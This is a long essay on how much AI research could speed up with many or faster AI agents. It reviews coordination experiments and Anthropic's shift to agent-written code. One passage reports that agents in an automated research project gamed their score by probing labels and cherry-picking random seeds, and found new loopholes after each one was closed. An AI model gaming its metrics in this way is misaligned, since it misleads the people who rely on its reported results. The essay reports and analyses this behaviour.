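A company can also use AI to raise serial speed, which is how fast one worker completes steps that must be done in order. *Superintelligence 5* compares this with adding workers, which helps only if people can split the task into parts they can do at the same time, and usually requires more communication. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

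With a λ of 0.5, thirty agents working at normal speed make progress about 5.5 times as fast as one agent. A single agent that thinks thirty times faster doesn't have to divide the work, wait for colleagues or share findings with them, so its speed-up could approach thirty. A company can also combine the two approaches by running five agents that each think six times faster, which would make progress about 13 times as fast.

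Faster thinking and typing could resolve the dilemma Brooks faced with OS/360. If his imagined team of ten excellent programmers had worked thirty times faster, they would have needed about four months instead of ten years, plus the time spent waiting for the computer. Hanson likewise imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending what feels to them like a lifetime on one piece of software.

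This advantage applies only to steps that don't require waiting for experiments. If waiting takes up 5% of the original time and cannot be shortened, the agent that thinks thirty times faster finishes the work about 12 times as fast. If waiting takes up 15%, it finishes 5.6 times as fast, which is hardly better than thirty ordinary agents. If waiting takes up half the time, it finishes less than twice as fast.

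Those figures are for a fast agent that follows one line of research at a time. It could instead switch between thirty projects, thinking about one while the experiments for the others run. With the same chips for experiments, it could then do anything thirty ordinary agents could, as long as it could keep track of all thirty projects. Greater speed should therefore be at least as useful as more agents if the two cost the same.

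Waits would seem very long to such an agent. An eight-hour experiment would give it the equivalent of ten days to think, and a three-month training run more than seven years. Another reader of Overcoming Bias compared very fast programmers to those of the punch-card era, who handed in their programs and waited for the results. Because every bug would mean a long wait, the reader expected the fast programmers to check their code much more thoroughly before running it. Extra thinking can also make each experiment more informative, but some results can only come from running the experiment.

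Yudkowsky suggested a way to tell whether thinking or equipment limits a field. Most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which implies that equipment is not their main constraint. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, and if astronomers thought twice as fast, they would mostly just spend longer waiting for telescope time. By this test, AI research looks more like astronomy, because companies run their chips day and night and ration them among researchers. The comparison is not exact, because a better algorithm can reduce the computing time an experiment needs, while astronomers cannot lengthen the night.

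Yudkowsky also considered how quickly fast thinkers could remove such a constraint. If slow instruments limit progress, a sensible organisation will invest in better ones, and people have had little reason to build instruments much faster than their own minds. But building equipment takes longer than writing software, so the delay could still matter in a short takeoff. He pictured a fast civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, trying to make the most of what it already knew.

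Faster copies also cost more to run. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so one em at thirty times the normal speed costs about as much as thirty ordinary ones. For language models, the cost usually rises more steeply, because they produce text one token after another, and chips usually produce more text in total when they serve many instances at once than when they run a single one as fast as possible. A company that wants faster thinking must normally accept less thinking overall, unless it finds better chips or a model that needs fewer steps.

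Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected minds to run very fast, but they were cautious about what speed would achieve. Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would remain a key factor in an intelligence explosion, partly because individual processors had sped up very little since 2004. He expected larger gains from algorithms that reach the same thought in fewer steps. Hanson calls it a myth that fast brain emulations would by themselves greatly raise economic growth. His claim is about an economy in which factories must make more computers, so it is a weaker objection to faster software research.

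### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copying also creates problems. Trammell accepts that today's AI instances are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. Even if every instance of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, were as clever as Einstein, they would share most of their biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about the subject.

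Even a weak correlation between copies' errors can make most of the copies redundant. If a company asks 1,000 copies to estimate how well an experiment will work, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of their estimates is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Adding another million copies would hardly improve it. Lambert's objection that the thousandth agent mostly repeats earlier ideas is also about this lack of variety.

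A critic of Hanson at Econlib raised this problem for ems. Hanson expects innovation to speed up, mainly through many small improvements that workers make on the job, but he also expects most ems to be copies of a few people. The critic asked why such similar innovators wouldn't slow innovation instead. Hanson's answer to the problem is that em teams would mix different thinking styles and sources of information, since teams without that mix would do worse.

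Developers can make AI instances differ by giving them different instructions, reading and starting points, or by using models from separate training runs. Trammell expects fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and continual learning to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. Developers would not need a different variant for every agent, because in the example above, ten fully independent models would match the thousand similar copies.

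But variety reduces the advantage of copying. Models trained for different specialties no longer share all their knowledge and habits, so they have more to explain to each other. A company would have to weigh the gain in ideas against the extra communication, as it does with people. Unlike with people, though, it can use varied models to look for ideas and identical copies for the routine work that follows.

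### Instances that drift apart

Copies of an AI have the same weights, but the information each has about a project depends on its own context, so they diverge as soon as they read different things. One copy may spend a day finding out that a certain filter damages the training data while another builds that filter into its plans.

How much a copy can read at once limits how well copies can keep up with one another's work. Suppose 1,000 copies each produce 500,000 tokens in a day's work, the amount Chan and colleagues reported for one set of research tasks. Together they produce 500 million tokens. A copy with a million-token context could hold only a five-hundredth of that, and would then have no room for its own work. If every copy read everything, total reading would also rise with the square of the number of copies, as it would among people.

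Most agents do not need to read most of the records, just as Google's developers do not read every change made each day. Agents can search the records when a question arises, write short summaries for one another and rely on automated tests to reveal conflicts. But a search helps only when an agent knows there is something to look for, and an agent writing a summary must guess what others will need.

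A shared past helps copies more with dividing work than with combining it. A developer can already copy an instance midway through a problem and have a hundred copies try different approaches, which Yudkowsky's chess players could not do. But no equally simple operation merges the hundred separate contexts into one instance that understands everything the copies found. Patel expects future AIs to solve this through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to their weights. Summaries lose detail, and a developer who retrains a model on the copies' records has to check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

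Working well in a group may also be a separate skill from intelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 experiment in which groups of people solved puzzles, negotiated and played checkers. A group's results depended more on its members' ability to coordinate than on their average intelligence or the intelligence of the smartest member. If the same is true of AI, copies of a more intelligent model will not necessarily work better as a team. However, a developer needs to teach a model this skill only once for every copy to have it.

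### Checking one another's work

Copies of an AI make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. The software engineer apenwarr warns that programmers who stop reviewing code because AI writes it much faster than anyone can review it will end up with prototypes that get buggier as they grow. Copies can review the code instead of people, but they may miss the same faults as the copy that wrote it.

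Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of faults. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will together miss only 0.1%. But if the reviewers are copies of one AI, and half of the faults each misses lie in a blind spot they all share, three will still miss about 5%, and a thousand would do no better. A different model, an automated test or an experiment may catch what the copies miss, though experiments would again mean waiting for results.

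Reviewing work does not necessarily make large groups less efficient than small ones. If each piece of work takes a quarter as long to review as to produce, reviewing uses a fifth of the workforce, whether there are ten agents or ten million. That lowers total output but leaves λ unchanged, so it would delay an explosion without stopping it. This share grows with the size of the group only if reviewers have to check each new piece against an increasing number of others. Dividing the work into largely independent parts can limit this, as it does in human software projects.

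### Copies with different aims

Bostrom expected copies with a common goal to avoid the conflicts that divide human groups, but identical copies can still have incompatible goals. If a manager tells each of two copies to make its own experiment succeed, both will request the last thousand available chips, even though they have the same motive and character.

Hanson expects plenty of politics among ems. Those copied from the same person form a clan, and they may favour one another over better-qualified outsiders. Shifting coalitions of clans could dominate firms, leading to a lot of wasteful lobbying and policy changes. Ems are copies of human beings, however, and have human loyalties and ambitions. An AI company can give all its agents one objective and change the instructions of any that compete too hard. This will be harder when it must judge each agent's contribution separately, because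 each agent then has a target of its own, which is to score well on whatever measure the company uses.

Copies could also agree completely with each other and still want something different from their owners. Patel expects conflicts inside the firm to disappear, but thinks the conflict between its AI managers and its shareholders would intensify, because the managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Investors, directors and regulators would have good reason to demand audits and approvals before trusting the company with larger decisions. Those checks would slow it down even if its AI researchers worked together without friction.

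## Do teams of AI agents lose performance to coordination in experiments?

Developers can already set several AI agents to work on one task, so researchers have begun to measure how much performance the agents lose to coordination. The results depend a lot on how much computation the team gets compared with a single agent. If five agents share the computation that one agent would have had, each gets a fifth of it, and the team can do better only if dividing the work makes it easier. If each agent gets the full amount, the team has five times as much and ought to do better or finish sooner. A company that wants faster research can't use a whole data centre for one agent's train of thought, so it cares mainly about how much sooner a larger team finishes, which few controlled studies measure.

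### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers. "Centralised" teams had a lead agent that handed out the work and checked it. In "decentralised" teams, every agent could talk to every other, and "hybrid" teams had a lead agent and some direct messages between members.

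Teams did far better than single agents at financial analysis. Single agents completed 34.9% of the tasks and centralised teams completed 63.1%, a relative improvement of 81%. One agent could follow regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings.

In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, hybrid teams 34.6% and independent teams 17.0%. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, which takes a single look-up, and another check the inventory, which everyone could already see, leaving only a third agent to place the stone and craft the wall.

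The effects were smaller on the other four sets of tasks. Decentralised teams did 9% better than single agents at web research, but independent teams did 35% worse. All the teams did slightly or moderately worse at repairing software. On average, over all the tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

The decentralised teams of three would probably finish no sooner than a single agent, so speed is not a reason to use them when they perform only as well as one agent. They took 26 turns on average (a turn is one round of reasoning and response), compared with about seven for a single agent. Even if all three agents took their turns at the same time, each would need almost nine.

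A single project can contain both kinds of task, as Anthropic researcher Carlini found in early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch, which took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build Linux for three families of processor.

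The agents had no leader and sent one another no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared code repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository's software made the later one choose another. Each agent merged its changes with everyone else's as soon as it finished a task. These changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

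While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each of the 16 agents could pick a different one to fix. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so the extra agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel and the agents' compiler to build a random selection of files. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that selection, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. This is a small example of what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, since a better test let the project use 16 agents instead of about one. But the test required a finished compiler that already gave the right answers, and people inventing something new rarely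 have an equivalent.

The compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tightened the automatic tests but could not get the agents to fix several of the remaining faults.

### How quickly the overhead grows

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns and found that it rose roughly as team size to the power of 1.72, slightly slower than the number of possible pairs of agents. On this curve, a team of ten would take 157 turns, about 22 times as many as a single agent. The researchers conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning in teams of more than three or four.

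The exponent is weak evidence about large teams, because the main experiments used no more than four agents. How a team was organised also mattered a great deal. Teams of three averaged 11 turns when their members worked independently and 26 when they all talked to one another. In a separate test of teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five.

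In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) let costs rise with team size instead. They tested groups of agents on 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a server. A single GPT-5 mini agent solved 29.6% of the tasks, while teams of three solved 34.1%, teams of five 34.8% and teams of seven 31.5%. The improvement from one agent to three falls from 15% to 3% if agents earn partial credit for each test they pass.

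These agents worked one after another. In the team of five, one explored the system, others solved the task, tested the solution and approved it, and the last wrote a summary. Adding agents therefore lengthened the process instead of dividing the work. With seven agents, an average of 50 attempts ran out of time, compared with about three for a single agent. These timeouts account for much of the decline. The experiment shows that extra stages of checking can help up to a point, but it has little bearing on agents that work in parallel.

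Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient team size. They had teams of one to 32 agents, running a version of the Kimi K2 model, build eight small web applications, such as a shop and a library system. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, so the researchers describe eight as roughly the best size. However, an agent may use few tokens because its team is well organised or because it has little to do. The measure also doesn't reflect how much of each application worked, and total token use kept rising as the team grew.

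Wu and colleagues then adapted the "surgical team" that Brooks favoured. A coordinator divides the job among specialists, passes each one the results it needs from the others and puts the parts together. Most specialists talk only to the coordinator, so the number of links grows in proportion to the team's size instead of the square of its size.

On five applications, the surgical team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system in which agents play roles such as product manager and engineer. The surgical team also used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so some of its advantage may have come from doing more work.

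The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closer. The surgical team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, using about the same number of tokens. The surgical team took 34% longer on average, mostly because of one application, and was about 6% slower on the other four. On two of the five applications, it completed no more functions than Claude Code.

The results suggest that a coordinator doesn't have to make a small team worse. They don't show that a coordinator lets a company use more agents, because Wu and colleagues did not compare surgical teams of different sizes. The applications also had only a few hundred lines of useful code each.

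### Agents that each know only part of the problem

People in a large organisation usually know only their own part of the work. Several experiments recreate this by giving each agent different information. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. Two agents write one feature each, in separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time, but neither sees the other's assignment, and a program merges their work only after both have finished.

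Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents delivered both features in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both. If working in parallel halved the time a pair needed, it could make two attempts while a single agent made one. At least one of the two would succeed 44% of the time if the attempts were independent. That is still slightly worse than the single agent, and it uses twice as many agents.

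Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts, where two sets of changes clash in the same lines, but did not raise the success rate. Code can merge without a conflict and still fail to work. The agents often left questions unanswered, sent repetitive progress reports and broke promises about what they would change. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one agent warning that adding a section of code would cause a conflict, and the other acknowledging the warning but adding the whole section anyway.

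In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger teams of up to 100 agents. They divided the data for each problem equally among the agents, who had to communicate until each could submit an answer to the whole problem. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent only has to collect a short result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting all the data, any agent may need information from any other. The researchers ran 1,620 experiments on 30 tasks, using three models whose weights anyone can download.

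Pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three models tested, lost between 15% and 49% of the success rate that a single agent achieved with all the data. Teams of 50 lost between 80% and 100% on the two harder levels. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, teams of 100 still gave the right answer more than 40% of the time on the easiest level, but teams of 50 or more never succeeded on the hardest. The total amount of data grew with the team, so some of the decline may come from the larger problem rather than from coordination.

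Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents often had the information they needed but failed to combine it. On the easiest level, 88% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were close to correct, but only 62% were fully correct. Agents usually did worse when they shared files instead of sending messages. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40% of the time when its agents broadcast messages to everyone and 32% when they left files for one another to read.

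Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, examined conversations to find where such losses begin. They gave 32 puzzles to 11 models from seven providers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A single agent with all the information could usually solve each puzzle. The researchers then split the information evenly between two copies of the same model, let them exchange up to 50 messages, and called the drop in score the "collaboration tax". They ran each test 50 times.

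They identified four stages at which a conversation can go wrong. Suppose two agents each have half of a map and must find a route across it:

- **Grounding:** an agent states something that neither half shows, such as a wall that doesn't exist.
- **Querying:** neither agent asks what lies on the other half.
- **Integration:** they choose a route without first writing down what the two halves show together.
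- **Re-derivation:** the agent that receives the proposed route accepts it without tracing it again.

When an agent invented a fact, the final answer was almost always wrong, because later steps could not correct the error. The best predictor of lost performance was whether the agents wrote down their combined information before deciding. Performance fell most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a route, because one wrong step makes every later step wrong.

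Sun and colleagues then added an instruction for each of the four stages and recovered a substantial part of the loss. A few sentences of advice would not have helped so much if the models had simply been unable to do the reasoning. CooperBench is less optimistic about prompting and argues that developers will have to train models to work together. Both could be right, because advice that works for a short puzzle may not be enough for two agents changing the same software.

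### Nine agents on a research problem

The experiment closest to AI research is an AI safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. It studied how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A small model judged which of two chat replies was better, making many mistakes, and a larger model trained on those judgements. The score was 0 if the larger model did no better than the small one and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct judgements.

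Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Each instance proposed ideas, ran experiments and posted its findings and code where the others could read them. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents had roughly seven times as long. The agents could also invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is still impressive, but it doesn't measure how much faster the agents worked.

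The project does isolate one coordination cost, the duplication of ideas. The researchers ran two teams of nine agents, and in one team they gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. That team improved much faster and ended with a higher score. In the other team, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Lambert's prediction that copies of a model will repeat one another's ideas came true with only nine agents, though a list of nine topics was enough to counter it. Writing 9,000 useful topics would be much harder. When the researchers had Claude produce a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was also heavily skewed towards a few approaches.

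Performance also depended on how the agents shared findings. Copying every finding into each agent's own workspace, where the agent could browse them all, worked best. Searching a database by keyword worked less well because an agent had to know what to look for. Browsing is practical with nine agents but would become much harder with thousands.

The agents also learned to cheat the scoring system. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best by chance. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and closing one loophole often led the agents to find another. If an automatic score is easy to exploit, a team that relies on it can waste a great deal of effort or mislead its owners.

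The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not been trying to improve. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the other successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, but the result fits Lambert's warning that improving one number may not produce a better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that people still chose the problem and designed the scoring.

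### Why some teams did well

The teams differed in how their work divided and in whether anything told them that the combined result worked.

| Task | How the work divided | What showed whether the whole worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Separate failing tests, later separate files | Automatic tests after each change | A working compiler |
| Safety research | A different direction for each agent | A score for every attempt | 0.97, against 0.23 for two people |
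| Financial analysis | Separate sources of information | Review by a lead agent | 81% better than one agent |
| Minecraft planning | Steps that had to follow one another | The game's response | 39–70% worse than one agent |
| Two features in one codebase | Overlapping changes | Nothing until both agents had finished | About half the success of one agent |
| Data split among agents | Equal shares, but the answer needed them all | Nothing | 15–49% worse for pairs, up to 100% for teams of 50 |

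Dividing the work cleanly seems to matter most. The financial teams gained without any automatic test, while the Minecraft teams did badly even though the game responded to every move. Tests become more important when parts overlap, as they did in the compiler and CooperBench. The compiler agents merged their changes after every task and soon found out if something had broken. The CooperBench pairs never saw their combined code, so they left the test of the whole system until the end, the mistake Brooks found on large projects.

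A shared workspace also seems to help more than conversation. The compiler agents coordinated through the code and never talked, while the CooperBench agents talked freely but could not see each other's work. The projects used different models and differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. *SILO-BENCH* shows that access to shared files is not enough if agents don't read and combine their contents.

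A lead agent can catch errors before they spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that mistakes caused 17 times as much extra work in independent teams as in single agents, but only 4.4 times as much in centralised teams. However, failure rates differed far less. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the extra work did not reliably predict overall performance.

The successful projects, unlike the failures, were not compared with a single agent. Carlini did not measure how long one agent would have needed for the compiler, and Wen and colleagues did not report what one could do in 800 hours. If λ, the parallelisation exponent, was 0.5 for the compiler, the 16 agents would have been four times as fast as one, which would have needed eight weeks and about $5,000. Three-quarters of the money would have been lost to working in parallel, yet the project would still look like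 a great success. A company in a hurry might gladly pay the extra money, as IBM did with OS/360.

### Do stronger models lose less?

In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the weakest models lost about half their score when they had to work in pairs. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best models lost something. A strong model paired with a weak one scored closer to a pair of strong models than to the midpoint between strong and weak pairs. Sander and colleagues found that extra agents helped GPT-5 mini but barely helped the weaker GPT-5 nano, which solved about 10% of the tasks however many agents it had.

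However, better models may have less need for a team. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent could complete about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents usually made the result worse, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead remained. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing when to use a team, not a universal principle. In 94% of the cases they checked on software repair and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help.

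The threshold applies to tasks of a given difficulty and to teams with no more computing power than a single agent. As models improve, tasks that once justified a team become easy enough for one agent. But developers will also attempt projects that no single agent could finish in a reasonable time, as Carlini did. He had given earlier models the same compiler project. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler could pass large test suites, but that compiler still could not compile any large real program.

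Capable models do not always cooperate, either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in a setting where an agent lost nothing by sharing information. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they had nothing to gain from doing so.

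Clear rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that were bad at coordinating, while a small reward for sharing helped models that had been withholding information. This suggests that developers can fix some of the losses without waiting for more intelligent models, but also that greater intelligence alone may not fix them.

Most of these studies used models from 2025, which are now far behind the best, so their exact figures are a poor guide to today's teams. The steady improvement in *The Collaboration Tax* is a better reason to expect smaller losses in future, although it comes from pairs solving short puzzles. None of the studies compared successive models in teams that grew to hundreds of agents, so they don't show whether better models also lose less in large groups.

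### What these tests leave out about research

Researchers split information artificially to measure coordination separately from ability. A company would rarely do this to its own agents. To sort a list of numbers, for example, it would put them in one place and run an ordinary program. Agents on a real project can also usually read the whole codebase and one another's records, as the compiler agents could. The heavy losses in *SILO-BENCH* and *The Collaboration Tax* therefore probably exaggerate what teams lose when all the relevant information fits into each agent's context.

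The split becomes realistic when a large group produces more than any one agent can read. Someone then has to combine the agents' findings, and the experiments suggest that agents are weakest at this step. But a company would have days or weeks to improve its summaries, indexes and tests, whereas agents in a benchmark have to use what the researchers give them.

Benchmarks also make some parts of teamwork easier than in real research. The experimenters choose a problem with a known answer and often decide who does what. In real research, agents have to find worthwhile questions, notice when two groups are pursuing the same idea and decide when to give up. The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closer to these conditions than the others, but they still supplied the problem, the score and the list of directions.

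Their training runs also took less than two hours each because the models were small, so an agent could test many ideas in five days, learning from each before trying the next. Frontier research involves much longer waits, which better communication would not shorten.

None of these studies tested larger and larger groups on one research problem, as Trammell proposed. The largest team in any of them had 100 agents and was solving exercises. The team that did research had nine agents, and its size would have to double about 21 times to reach the 20 million that OpenAI might be able to run.

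## What happened inside AI companies when agents began writing most of the code?

AI companies have in effect run these experiments on a far larger scale, with thousands of employees and real products but no control group. Anthropic has published the most about it. In little more than a year, its engineers went from writing nearly all of their code to writing very little of it, and each time one part of the work sped up, another became the bottleneck.

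Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company merged (added to the official copy that everyone shares). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of it. Output per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents could work on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

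### When reading code takes longer than writing it

Anthropic's engineers still had to read what Claude wrote, and the company says that human review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew. Suppose, for example, that a team writes ten changes a day and its reviewers can read twelve. If agents raise the output to 40, the backlog grows by 28 changes a day, and faster agents would make it grow faster still. After 20 working days the backlog stands at 560, and a change that joins the queue then will wait about nine weeks. By that time the rest of the code will be different, and the change may no longer work with it.

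The team can keep up with review if people stop reading every change. If automatic checks settle three-quarters of the changes, people have ten a day left to read, which they can manage. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran this reviewer over old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai.

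This result is useful because the engineers had missed all of those bugs, but it doesn't show how many faults Claude would miss that an engineer would catch. Claude is also reviewing code that Claude wrote, so it may overlook the same kinds of faults in review as it did when writing.

Human review did not limit the volume of code for long. Merges per day at Anthropic rose about sevenfold between May and early September, and reached 30,000 on one day. If 2,000 people had shared the reviewing that day, each would have had 15 changes to read on top of their other work. Either reviewers have become much faster with Claude's help, or people now read much less of the code. Faster review saves work, but reading less may only postpone the work until faults turn up in use.

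### More ideas than anyone can pursue

When code took less effort to write, choosing what to build also became harder. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. Google had earlier faced a smaller version of this problem with Rosie, its tool for large-scale code changes. Lambert had predicted a shortage of worthwhile tasks for hundreds of agents, which is compatible with Anthropic's account if most of the new ideas are not worth much.

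Anthropic has tested whether Claude could take over some of the decisions about what to do next in research. Its researchers found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether Claude's next step was better than the person's. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons in April 2026, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model the previous November.

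However, the person had chosen badly at each of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the person's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Always following Claude's advice would therefore replace good decisions with worse ones as well as correcting bad ones. To benefit most, a researcher would have to know when their own choice was bad, which takes much of the judgement that Claude was supposed to supply. The test also covered steps within a project, which are easier to judge than choices between projects.

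Claude has also replaced some of the conversation between colleagues. One employee described work as having run on a "gift economy" of small favours, such as helping someone get a script running. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favour in return, but the employee called each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Brooks would have counted this as time saved, since a question to Claude interrupts nobody. Relying on Claude may also leave people with a weaker grasp of the overall work. One staff member described days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

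### Why lines of code overstate the gain

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It does not reward people for writing more lines, so they have no obvious reason to pad their code. But when code takes less effort to write, engineers take on jobs that previously weren't worth the effort.

In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's ordinary output, because Anthropic had never thought these errors important enough to spend that much of anyone's time on them. As a company moves on to lower-priority jobs, the average value of each line of code falls, even if the code is as good as before.

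Staff surveys avoid part of this problem by asking about work people would have done anyway. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is very unlikely to mean a fourfold uplift in Kwa's sense, which covers meetings and thinking as well as code. An engineer can produce four times as much code and still spend as long in meetings.

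### The code outgrows Git

By October, the bottleneck had moved again. Anthropic (2026) announced that coding was no longer the bottleneck in building systems or doing research. The bottleneck was now "developer infrastructure built for human scale", meaning the shared systems that store, build and test the code.

Anthropic had kept its code in Git, the industry's standard system. Git gives every user a complete copy of the code and its history, so people can work offline and combine their changes later. Linus Torvalds designed it for the Linux kernel, whose many maintainers look after separate parts. Cursor's *git at any scale* argues that few companies work this way and that Git's design now hinders more than it helps. Cursor sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its own code. Its agents are always online, so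 they gain nothing from being able to work offline.

According to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026), a compressed working copy of the code took up more than 25 gigabytes, and automated testing alone fetched the code about 25 million times a day. Fetching a full copy each time would have moved over 600 million gigabytes daily. Even on the busiest day, there were about 800 fetches for every merged change, which gives some idea of how much integration work machines now do. The load can also grow faster than the number of changes, because if merges rise tenfold while the codebase doubles in size, the traffic from fetching full copies rises twentyfold.

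Anthropic first coped by running duplicates of the repository, several hundred at the peak. This helped for a while, but the duplicates became harder to operate as merges increased. A team of seven then built a replacement called Scion, along with a code review tool called Antique and half a dozen related systems, and moved the whole company over in five months. During those months, the volume of code merged per day rose tenfold.

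Scion keeps the code in a central store and assumes that every user has a permanent connection to it. Each entry lists only the files that changed, with pointers to their contents. According to Anthropic, Scion needs a two-hundredth of the processing power and memory that the duplicates needed, and machines running tests or research jobs get their code in seconds instead of minutes. The change also freed 25% of the processor capacity used for automated testing.

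Engineers supervised the agents in this work. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) highlights the company's remark that adversarial review, in which a model looks for flaws in a piece of work, was very effective but sometimes short-sighted. Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to meet hypothetical problems.

### What the merge count measures

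Anthropic compares an average of about 2,500 merges a day in May with more than 30,000 in September. Its chart, which Willison annotated, gives a fuller picture:

| Time in 2026 | Merges per weekday |
|---|---|
| January | about 1,000 |
| Late May | about 3,000 |
| Mid-July | 6,000–8,000 |
| Mid-August | over 10,000 |
| Early September | about 17,000 |
| 9 September | 30,401 |

The September figure is a peak and the May figure is an average, so the sustained rise was probably closer to sevenfold than twelvefold. The September peak was still about three-quarters of Google's usual daily total in 2015, though Anthropic has a far smaller staff.

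The unit of measurement changed during the same period. Between late May and mid-July, change requests in Antique replaced Git pull requests as the way to propose changes. If agents now split their work into smaller pieces, the number of proposed changes can rise faster than the amount of work.

Growth became steep in August, just after Antique had taken over almost completely. That timing is consistent with a bottleneck being removed. Willison instead guesses that a key factor was the arrival of more capable models, which Anthropic released to the public in June. Both explanations may be right, and the chart is not enough to distinguish between them.

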